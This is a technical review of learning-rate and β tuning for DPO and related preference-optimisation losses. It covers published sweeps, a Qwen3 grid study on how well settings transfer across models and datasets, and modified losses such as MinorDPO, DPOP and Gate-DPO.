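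With length normalisation, the effect on the loss when both responses become less likely also depends on which one is longer. If each loses 20 nats of log-probability, the summed margin and the DPO loss stay the same. The length-normalised loss rises from 0.693 to 0.826 when the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400, because the chosen response loses more log-probability per token. If the lengths are swapped, the loss falls to 0.576, so length normalisation can reward making both responses less likely.

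The conversion also fails if the loss has no reference model. SimPO, as Kruzhilov sets it out, uses

−log σ(βm − γ)

where m is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, and γ is a target. Unlike DPO's margin, which starts at zero, m measures the model's current preference, which can already be large in either direction.

Suppose β is 10 and γ is 3 in SimPO. If the model initially favours the chosen response by 0.2 nats per token, βm − γ is −1 and the pair starts with a weight of 0.73. If it favours the rejected response by the same amount, βm − γ is −5 and the weight is 0.99. Under DPO, both pairs would start at 0.5. Unless the developer raises γ in proportion, raising β in SimPO also lowers the per-token gap at which βm reaches γ, from 0.3 nats when β is 10 to 0.15 when β is 20.

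DPO multiplies the log-ratio of the two responses by the same β under both the trained model and the reference model. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives the reference model a separate weight. Setting that weight to zero, as SimPO in effect does, removes any constraint in the loss on how far the model may move from its starting point. Cho notes that training can still learn the correct ranking. But β in such a loss no longer corresponds to a KL penalty, so dividing it by the response length does not give an equivalent β for DPO.

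## Which settings have sweeps found best, and do they carry over?

For full fine-tuning with DPO, the best learning rates in published sweeps mostly lie between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the best values of β mostly lie between 0.003 and 0.1. Settings that work best on one model or dataset often do badly on another. In the largest study, the worst settings made a model perform worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from, so the learning rate and β are both worth tuning for each model and dataset.

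### Sweeps over β and the learning rate

In 2024, Hugging Face tested a range of β values on two chat models, Zephyr and OpenHermes. Two later studies searched over both β and the learning rate.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference losses on several models and tasks. For DPO they tried six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.1 on chat and summarization and up to 0.2 on mathematics, with three or four learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶. Each run lasted one epoch with batches of 128, after SFT at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

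In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched in two stages. They first fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1. They then tried each of the two best values at four other learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. This takes 15 runs instead of the 35 needed for a full grid of the same values, but it can miss a β that only works well at a different learning rate.

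The table gives the best DPO settings from both studies. "Own responses" means that the model wrote both responses in each pair itself.

| Model | Preference data | Best rate | Best β | Rate ÷ β | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
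| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Pan and colleagues |
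| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Pan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Own responses | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Pan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Own responses | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Pan and colleagues |

The best β is below the usual default of 0.1 in nine of the ten cases, and it is 0.01 or less in all the UltraFeedback cases. At a β of 0.003, a pair saturates only at a margin of about 980 nats, so in those runs it must have been mainly the learning rate and the number of steps that limited how far the model moved.

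Several of the best settings lie at the edge of the range the researchers tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO got steadily worse on the Llama models as they lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The highest rate they tested was 10⁻⁶, so the best rate for the two Llama models on UltraFeedback could be higher. The best β that Pan and colleagues found, 0.005, was also the lowest they tried.

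Near the optimum, the exact setting matters little. The best DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 26.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and the three best runs averaged 26.2, compared with 10.3 for the SFT model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best run scored 11.4 and the top three averaged 11.2. Pan and colleagues published only their winning settings, so the same comparison can't be made for their search.

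β can matter far more for other losses. ASFT, which treats the chosen and rejected responses as two separate yes-or-no classifications, originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it at a fixed learning rate, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 points.

### The ratio of learning rate to β

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against the learning rate divided by β. For each loss, the curves for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models were similar in shape and slightly shifted from each other. The ratio roughly measures how loosely a run is constrained, because a higher learning rate moves the model further per step and a smaller β delays saturation.

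Of the five winning ratios for UltraFeedback in the table, the largest is about 5.5 times the smallest. The two ratios for mathematics are almost equal, but both are at most a tenth of the smallest UltraFeedback ratio. A developer who moves to a larger model with the same data might therefore start from the same ratio, but it is no guide for a new task. Two runs with the same ratio are also not equivalent, because with AdamW a higher β does little to slow the early steps.

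The best β also depends on the reference model. Pre-DPO restarts training from the SFT model but uses the model from a first round of preference training as the reference. With a DPO-trained reference, the best β was between 0.05 and 0.2. For three of the four models, this was 5 to 40 times the best β in the first round, and for the fourth it was unchanged.

The loss weights may explain this. Suppose the first round gave a pair a margin of 30 nats over the SFT model. When the second round starts again from the SFT model, the pair's margin is 30 nats below that of the new reference, so at a β of 0.1 its weight starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin over the SFT model reaches 30 nats, and to 0.05 at about 60 nats. A high β therefore restrains the model much later than in ordinary DPO.

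### SmolLM3 and the direction of β

Hugging Face swept β from 0.01 to 0.99 for SmolLM3, using the APO-zero loss. Its playbook describes lower values as keeping the model closer to the reference, which is the reverse of the standard description.

The formula for APO-zero does not support this. With r_c and r_r for the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began, the loss is

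−σ(βr_c) + σ(βr_r)

The push on a response has size βσ(βr)σ(−βr), which is greatest when r is zero and shrinks as r moves away from zero in either direction. At a β of 0.99, the push falls to about a fifth of its initial size once r has moved 3 nats from zero. At a β of 0.01, r has to move about 300 nats for the same drop. A lower β therefore lets the model move further, as in DPO.

The playbook's description makes more sense if β is read as the strength of the preference signal, which is the other common reading. That reading holds for plain SGD at very small values of β, but AdamW removes most of the effect. Measuring the KL divergence of each SmolLM3 run would show which description fits.

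In all six set-ups where Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned APO-zero, the best β was between 0.0005 and 0.01, which is at or below the bottom of the range swept for SmolLM3 with the same loss. Different data could explain this. SmolLM3's chosen responses came from a model with over 50 times as many parameters as the one that wrote the rejected responses, and pairs with such a large gap in quality may need a higher β.

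### The best β depends on the gap in quality

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how this gap affects the best β by training Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic-HH. The low-gap version was the original pairs, in which the rejected response is often nearly as good as the chosen one. For the high-gap version, they replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with the chosen ones in the dataset.

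On low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 42 to 33 per cent. On high-gap pairs, a higher β tended to raise the win rate. Wu and colleagues argue that low-gap pairs are informative and justify large updates, while a low β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting. A higher β makes high-gap pairs saturate sooner.

The two versions also differ in where the rejected responses came from. A Pythia model probably assigns higher probability to text from another Pythia model than to the original responses, and that alone can change how DPO behaves. The experiment therefore shows that the best β depends on the pairs, but not that the gap in quality is the only reason.

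Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so Wu and colleagues propose adjusting β for each batch. Their method, β-DPO, computes

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + c(M − M₀)]

Here β₀ is the base value, typically 0.1, and M is the average of β₀Δ over the batch. M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the adjustment. If β₀ is 0.1 and the running average margin is 20 nats, M₀ is 2. With c at 0.5, a batch with an average margin of 30 nats then gets a β of 0.15, and one with an average of 10 nats gets 0.05.

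M reflects how well the current model separates the pairs, not an outside judgement of their quality. All margins are zero at the first step, so β starts at β₀ regardless of the batch. Later, the method mainly speeds up saturation on pairs the model has already learned.

β-DPO also filters each batch. It keeps 80 per cent of the pairs, chosen at random with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on M₀, so pairs with unusually large or small margins tend to drop out. Very large margins suggest that the model has little left to learn from a pair, and very negative ones may mean that the label is wrong.

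For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5 per cent with ordinary DPO, 55.2 with the dynamic β alone, 53.4 with filtering alone and 57.1 with both. For the 410-million-parameter model, filtering helped more than the dynamic β did. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled rate rose from 21.0 to 23.6, but the raw win rate fell from 21.6 to 20.4.

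Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40 per cent high-gap pairs, ordinary DPO won 29.2 per cent of comparisons, the batch-level version 34.9 per cent and the pair-level version 16.8 per cent. This may be partly because the formula sets no lower limit on β. With c at 0.5, a pair whose value of β₀Δ is 2 below the running average gets a β of zero. If the value is lower still, β is negative and the loss favours the rejected response. Batch averages vary less, so they rarely fall that far below the running average.

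### The Qwen3 grid study

The most thorough evidence on learning rate and β together comes from Mahadik and colleagues (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using SFT at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, then ran DPO on them.

Every run used Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference dataset used to train Olmo 3 Instruct. Training used AdamW and made one pass over 258,622 pairs in batches of 128, which took 2,031 steps. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then declined linearly.

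Mahadik and colleagues tested all five model sizes on the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings at every size, from one for each of the two smallest models to nine for the 4B model. With further runs on a second dataset and on three Llama models, the study covers 142 settings and used about 11,800 H100 GPU-hours, including evaluation.

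They tested every model on eleven benchmarks. Four use another language model to judge chat quality: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses against a pool of other models. The other seven are *static* tests with fixed answers or automatic checks, including GSM8K for mathematics, HellaSwag for common sense and IFEval for following instructions. To combine scores on different scales, they subtracted each benchmark's average across settings from its scores, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the results across benchmarks.

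### A bad setting can cost more than DPO gains

On the 4B model, Mahadik and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and four β values, from 0.01 to 0.08. The best combination was about 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5 per cent of direct comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, a win rate of 73.3 per cent, so the worst combination was roughly 119 points below the SFT model.

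Varying each setting over an eightfold range was therefore enough to turn a large improvement into a clear loss. Every learning rate in that grid was at least 3.75 times lower than the SFT rate, so a developer can follow the usual advice to lower the rate and still get a worse model.

The SFT sweep in the same study seems less sensitive to learning rate, since only the highest of its five rates, 5 × 10⁻⁴, was consistently poor. However, the published scores for that sweep are relative to the other runs at each model size, so they show which rates did better but not how much a poor rate reduced quality.

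### Larger models mostly preferred lower rates

The table gives the best setting at each size for all eleven benchmarks together, for the chat benchmarks alone, and for the static benchmarks alone. The last column is the SFT learning rate divided by the best overall DPO learning rate.

| Model | Best overall (rate, β) | Best for chat | Best for static tests | SFT rate ÷ DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
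| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 7.5 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 3.75 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 15 |
| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 30 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 75 |

The best overall learning rate rose from the 0.6B model to the 1.7B model, then fell by a factor of 20 between the 1.7B and 14B models, as the number of parameters grew about eightfold. Mahadik and colleagues treat this as a description of five models, not as a scaling law.

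The best preference-training rate may fall with model size because each layer of a larger model adds up more terms, so the output can change more when each parameter moves by about the learning rate. But this should affect SFT as well, and the study used one SFT rate for all sizes. That may partly explain why the ratio of the SFT rate to the preference-training rate grew from 3.75 to 75. Tülu 3's developers lowered both rates for the larger model, and the ratio stayed at 10.

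The best learning rate also depends on what the model is for. For the 8B and 14B models, the best rate on static tests was ten times the best rate on chat benchmarks. Static tests make up seven of the eleven components of the overall score, and giving the two groups equal weight lowers the best rate for the 8B model from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

β was 0.01 in every overall winner, but that was also the lowest value in the grid. The sweeps on Llama and Mistral models found even lower values best on some data, so the true optimum for Qwen3 could be below 0.01.

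### Settings from one model can fail on the next

To measure how well settings transfer, Mahadik and colleagues picked the best of the nine shared settings on one model and scored it on another. The score, called *regret*, is zero for the best setting on the target model and one for the worst.

How well a setting carried over did not vary consistently with model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both did best with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01. This setting was almost the worst of the nine on the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret on the 8B model was only 0.287. The best setting for the 8B model also did well on the 4B model, with a regret of 0.028, but the best setting for the 4B model had a regret of 0.784 on the 14B model.

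When all nine settings are ranked by chat quality, the models fall into two groups by size. The rankings were broadly similar for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative. A developer who tunes on a very small model to save computing time could therefore choose settings that are poor for a larger one.

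The best settings also don't necessarily carry over between model families, even when the models are similar in size. The overall rankings for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of −0.40. The best overall learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the Llama model, four times the best for the Qwen3 model.

### Other data reversed the preferences

Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows the best overall setting for each dataset and the regret from using it on the other dataset.

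| Model | Best on Dolci (rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

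For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other.

The reversal may be partly due to the length of the runs. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one epoch took 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. For the 8B and 14B models, the winning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. The models may have needed to move a similar total distance, which takes a higher rate in a shorter run. The match is this close partly by accident, because both winning rates are at the edges of the grid. Training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would test the explanation directly.

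Run length does not explain why β also rose, since a shorter run should need less restraint. The other sweeps on UltraFeedback found β values of 0.003 to 0.01 best in runs of about the same length, but none tried a learning rate above 10⁻⁶. The higher β may have compensated for the higher learning rate. With a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.04, the ratio of learning rate to β is 10⁻⁴, within the range of the best settings from those sweeps.

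### Which measurements to trust

Validation loss is a poor way to choose between runs, even those with the same β. Choosing the run with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 on the overall score and 0.62 on chat quality. A model's accuracy at ranking its training pairs predicted overall quality well for the two smallest models, but for the three larger ones its correlation with quality was between −0.40 and 0.11.

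In an earlier experiment in the same study, Mahadik and colleagues ran an automated search of 20 trials per model size to minimise validation loss. For the 1.7B model, the search picked a learning rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, which was higher than the SFT rate in the main experiments, and that run came 16th of 18 on chat quality. For the 4B model, it picked 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, and that run was the best of 19 on static tests but 16th on chat. These runs started from different SFT checkpoints, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those from the main grid.

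Rankings of settings were much more consistent across chat benchmarks than across static ones. The average correlation between two chat benchmarks was between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for two static tests. Static tests can validly produce different rankings because they measure different abilities, and DPO can improve one while harming another. The best setting on one static test is therefore a poor guide to the best setting on the others.

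Relying on a single chat benchmark can also be misleading. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval 2 ranking of the nine settings correlated negatively with each of the other three chat rankings (between −0.17 and −0.42), while those three agreed closely with one another. The UltraFeedback sweeps on other models relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2, so their results call for some caution.

The choice of judge mattered less. A Qwen judge and a Gemma judge gave very similar overall chat rankings for models of 1.7B parameters and above, with correlations of at least 0.90. For the 0.6B model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its responses were too alike to tell apart.

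### Rankings appear early in a run

Developers can compare settings without finishing every run. After 600 steps, about 30 per cent of training, the overall ranking of the Qwen3 runs already resembled the final one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.63 for the 14B model. The 4B run that ranked first after 600 steps also ranked first at the end.

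Checkpoints from much earlier in training are less reliable. At step 200, the chat rankings of the 8B and 14B models were only weakly related to the final order. Warm-up ended at about that point, so the runs had barely trained at their full learning rates. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking after 20 per cent of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final one, but this rose to 0.72 after 30 per cent.

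Mahadik and colleagues also used the finished runs to simulate automated search methods. With time for eight full runs on each of two parallel workers, methods that learn from earlier trials found better settings than random search did. CQR, which predicts a range of likely scores for each untried setting, was the most consistent. With time for only about two full runs in total, no method beat random search.

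### How firm the results are

The study ran each DPO setting with only one random seed, so some of the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is luck. Luck may also partly explain oddities such as the setting that came nearly last at 4B but did fairly well at 8B. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the benchmarks that make up the overall score, the same setting ranked first in 48 to 71 per cent of resamples. That is far more than the 11 per cent expected by chance among nine settings, but it leaves considerable doubt about which setting is best.

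Many of the best settings were at the edge of a grid, so they show which direction to search but not where the optimum is. Only one alternative dataset was tested, which is enough to show that the preference between settings can reverse but not how often it does. The trend with model size rests on a single model family, because the three Llama models came from two releases.

### A procedure for tuning both settings

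Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching learning rate and β jointly on the target model, using short runs to reduce the number of candidate settings. A search for full fine-tuning could start from values in the sweeps above and proceed as follows.

1. Fix the dataset, batch size and number of epochs first. The best learning rate depends on the number of steps, so changing any of these later means tuning again.
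2. Choose several tests that match the purpose of the model, and score the SFT checkpoint on all of them. Any setting that ends below that score is doing harm.
3. Start nine runs, with learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ and β values of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1. Plan the learning-rate schedule for the full length, so that any run can continue.
4. Pause at 30 per cent of training, score all nine models and finish only the best three. This costs 4.8 full runs instead of 9, plus the evaluations.
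5. If the winner is at the edge of the grid, add runs beyond that edge. If quality peaked before the end of a run, try a lower rate as well.
6. Repeat the two best settings with a different random seed. If the seeds differ by as much as the settings do, choose the lower learning rate, which is less likely to damage abilities that the tests do not cover.

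## Can the loss be changed to tolerate larger steps?

The loss can probably be changed to tolerate larger steps, but few researchers have tested this directly. Several modified losses stop the chosen response from losing probability, and some degrade less than DPO in long runs. Most of the evidence comes from learning rates that already suit DPO. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an exception because it compares rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

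As before, r_c and r_r are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began, and Δ = r_c − r_r. DPO pushes r_c up and r_r down with equal strength, and adding the same amount to both leaves its loss unchanged. Most remedies alter one or both of these properties.

### Anchoring the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term:

DPO loss + w · (SFT loss on the chosen response)

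Pang and colleagues added an SFT term to the loss for mathematics, and Meta used one with w = 0.2 for Llama 3. With this term, the total loss rises if both responses become less likely while the margin stays the same. The term also keeps raising the probability of the chosen response after the pair has saturated.

The effect of w depends on whether the SFT loss is a sum or an average over tokens. In the running example, with 300-token responses and a β of 0.1, DPO's push on each log-probability starts at 0.05. A summed SFT loss with w = 0.2 adds 0.2 to the upward push, making it five times as strong as the downward one. An averaged SFT loss adds 0.0007, or about 1 per cent of DPO's push, rising to 13 per cent when the pair's weight has fallen to 0.05.

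An SFT term that is too strong can make both the preferred and rejected responses more likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues saw this with CPO, a loss that combines an SFT term with a DPO-like comparison but has no reference model.

Llama 3 is the best evidence that an SFT term allows larger steps, but only a sweep over learning rates with and without the term could separate its effect from the effects of Meta's other changes.

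DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

−log σ(β[r_c − r_r − λ · max(0, −r_c)])

Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected response by 30, with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the margin is 29 nats and the pair's weight has fallen to about 0.05. With λ = 50, the value Xie and colleagues used, the bracket becomes 29 − 50 = −21 and the weight returns to 0.89. The upward push on the chosen response is 51 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one until the chosen response returns to its starting log-probability. Xie and colleagues point out that λ has to be tuned together with β.

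### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Xie and colleagues blame DPO's instability on excessive penalties for rejected responses. Their loss, MinorDPO, pushes the rejected response down only while it is more likely than it was at the start:

−log σ(β[r_c − max(0, r_r)])

Raising the chosen response's probability usually raises the rejected one's too, and the loss then counteracts that rise. When the rejected response is below its starting probability, the loss only pushes the chosen response up, with a weight of σ(−βr_c), where r_c is the chosen response's gain in log-probability since the start of training. This amounts to SFT with a push that weakens as r_c grows. At a β of 0.1, the push has mostly faded once r_c reaches 29 nats.

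At both learning rates, the chosen and rejected responses became less likely in DPO runs with β between 0.02 and 0.2, while the chosen response became more likely with MinorDPO. Xie and colleagues also saw DPO models start to repeat tokens or produce stray symbols at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. They report that MinorDPO works at a much higher rate without ruining the model, though it then needs larger batches. It may tolerate a rate closer to that of SFT because it behaves more like SFT, but the model learns less from what is wrong with the rejected response.

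Other losses weaken the downward push without removing it, or strengthen the upward one. The table compares the two pushes in each loss.

| Loss | Replaces Δ in the DPO loss | Upward push ÷ downward push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | r_c − r_r | 1 |
| DPOP | r_c − r_r − λ · max(0, −r_c) | 1 + λ if r_c is negative, otherwise 1 |
| MinorDPO | r_c − max(0, r_r) | No downward push if r_r is negative, otherwise 1 |
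| DPO-Shift | r_c − f · r_r | 1/f |
| Gate-DPO | r_c − g · r_r | 1/g |
| AdaDPO | c · r_c − r_r | c |

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected term by a number f slightly below 1. They proved that, when the two gradients point in similar directions, this raises the chosen response's probability relative to DPO but usually slows the growth of the margin. In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.9. Under DPO, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of −0.35 and the margin grows at 0.55. With f = 0.8, these rates become −0.08 and 0.37. With f = 0.6, the chosen log-probability rises at 0.19, but the rejected one no longer falls.

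The factor f also makes the loss respond to changes that both responses share. If both lose 40 nats of log-probability, DPO's margin is unchanged, but with f = 0.95 the modified margin falls by 2 nats. With f above 1, the effect reverses, and the loss falls when both responses become less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text, although plain DPO worked in the same set-up.

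Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, weakens the downward push only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. Its factor is

g = σ(a(s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. By default a is 50 and τ is 0.10. The push is almost at full strength when s is 0.37, at half strength when s is 0.10, and at 8 per cent when s is 0.05. The training treats g as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by manipulating it.

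Gating also delays saturation, because a fall in the rejected response's probability now adds less to the margin. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic-HH, the average push on the chosen response shrank by 25 per cent during training with gating and by 44 per cent under DPO. Slower saturation helps the chosen response but limits the updates less, so the learning rate and the length of the run matter more.

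AdaDPO, from Chen and colleagues, strengthens the upward push as the model learns to separate the pair. The version they tested uses

c = exp(r_c/L_c − r_r/L_r), with a maximum of 2

where L_c and L_r are the lengths of the responses in tokens. With 300-token responses and a margin of 30 nats, c is only e^0.1, or 1.11, and it does not reach 2 until the margin is about 208 nats. At ordinary margins AdaDPO is therefore close to DPO, which fits its modest gains. It had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in most of the settings tested, but a higher raw win rate in only 9 of 16. On Arena-Hard, DPO's best model scored 42.9 per cent and AdaDPO's 41.5, a difference within the margin of error.

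### Balancing the pushes by gradient length

A fixed factor cannot suit every pair, because the balance needed depends on the gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues measure them during training. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that their ratio is ‖s_r‖/‖s_c‖, the length of the rejected response's gradient divided by that of the chosen one. Up to a common factor, the changes from a small step are then

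change in log π(y_c | x) ∝ ‖s_c‖‖s_r‖(1 − ρ)

change in log π(y_r | x) ∝ −‖s_r‖²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the cosine between the gradients. The chosen response never falls and the rejected one never rises. In the example above, the chosen response now rises at 0.12 and the rejected one falls at 0.18. The margin grows at 0.31 instead of 0.55, and as ρ approaches 1, learning stops altogether. To save time, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapter layers and smooths them over many steps, so individual pairs can still depart from this ideal.

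Chen, Wu and colleagues report their largest DPO gain on Mistral 7B, where calibration raised the average score on six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated run looks faulty. It scored 22.7 per cent on ARC, about what guessing would give, yet solved 37.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. Its scores on three tests were also identical to those of a failed run with a different loss. Five other losses each averaged between 35.9 and 36.4 without calibration, so the calibrated DPO run only reached the same range.

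DPO gained less on the other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, its average rose from 44.8 to 45.3. On Pythia 2.8B, its average on four tests rose from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the smoothing. The Pythia run is more relevant to large steps because it used QLoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is typical of SFT with adapters. Runs at several learning rates would show whether calibration widens the usable range.

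### Changing where training stops

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a finite target instead:

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

At a β of 0.1 the target is 5 nats. If a large step takes the margin to 12 nats, the gradient reverses and brings it back, which DPO's loss never does. But IPO still depends only on the margin, so it cannot correct a fall that both responses share. Cal-DPO addresses this by adding two targets to the DPO loss:

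DPO loss + (r_c − 1/(2β))² + (r_r + 1/(2β))²

Mouiche and Bahi compared these losses on the Pythia model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1. The table shows changes since SFT, in nats.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
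| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO had smaller side effects than DPO even after accounting for its smaller margin. For each nat of margin gained, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 0.17 nats with Gate-DPO and 1.9 with DPO. The exact sizes are uncertain, because Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of only 4.8 nats for chosen responses under DPO in a separate comparison with the same training budget. But gating raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried.

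Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which DPO is derived. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which have the form

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · f(t), where t = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

For the KL divergence, f(t) is t log t, which is lowest when t is 1/e, or 0.37. That minimum is the source of the loss of at least 1 nat in their analysis of DPO. They show that ruling out this effect requires an f whose minimum is at 1 or above, although that alone does not guarantee success. Their choice, (log t)²/2, has its minimum at exactly 1 and gives the SquaredPO loss:

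−log σ(β[r_c · e^(−r_c) − r_r · e^(−r_r)])

SquaredPO is DPO with β multiplied by e^(−r) for each response, where r is the change in the response's log-probability, so a response that loses 2 nats has its β multiplied by 7.4. At a base β of 0.01, DPO saturates at a margin of 294 nats, while SquaredPO saturates once the rejected response alone has lost about 4.2 nats.

On Reddit summaries, the SquaredPO model won 51.0 per cent of comparisons with its starting model after four epochs, while the DPO model won only 34.7 per cent. But SquaredPO's win rate was 50.8 per cent after one epoch, and an unchanged copy of the starting model would score 50. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but did not clearly improve the summaries, which may be because it restrains the model more tightly. DPO with a β of about 0.7 would saturate at a similar distance, so it would be a fairer comparison than DPO with a β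 of 0.01.

### Removing the reference model

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen, compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a target γ. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that DPO in effect has a separate γ for each pair, equal to the reference model's preference between the two responses multiplied by β. SimPO replaces these per-pair targets with one target for the whole dataset, which saves memory but adds a setting to tune.

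SimPO still needs low learning rates. Meng, Xia and Chen searched rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6, and also tuned β. They warn that training SimPO at a rate of 10⁻⁵ can produce incoherent or repetitive text.

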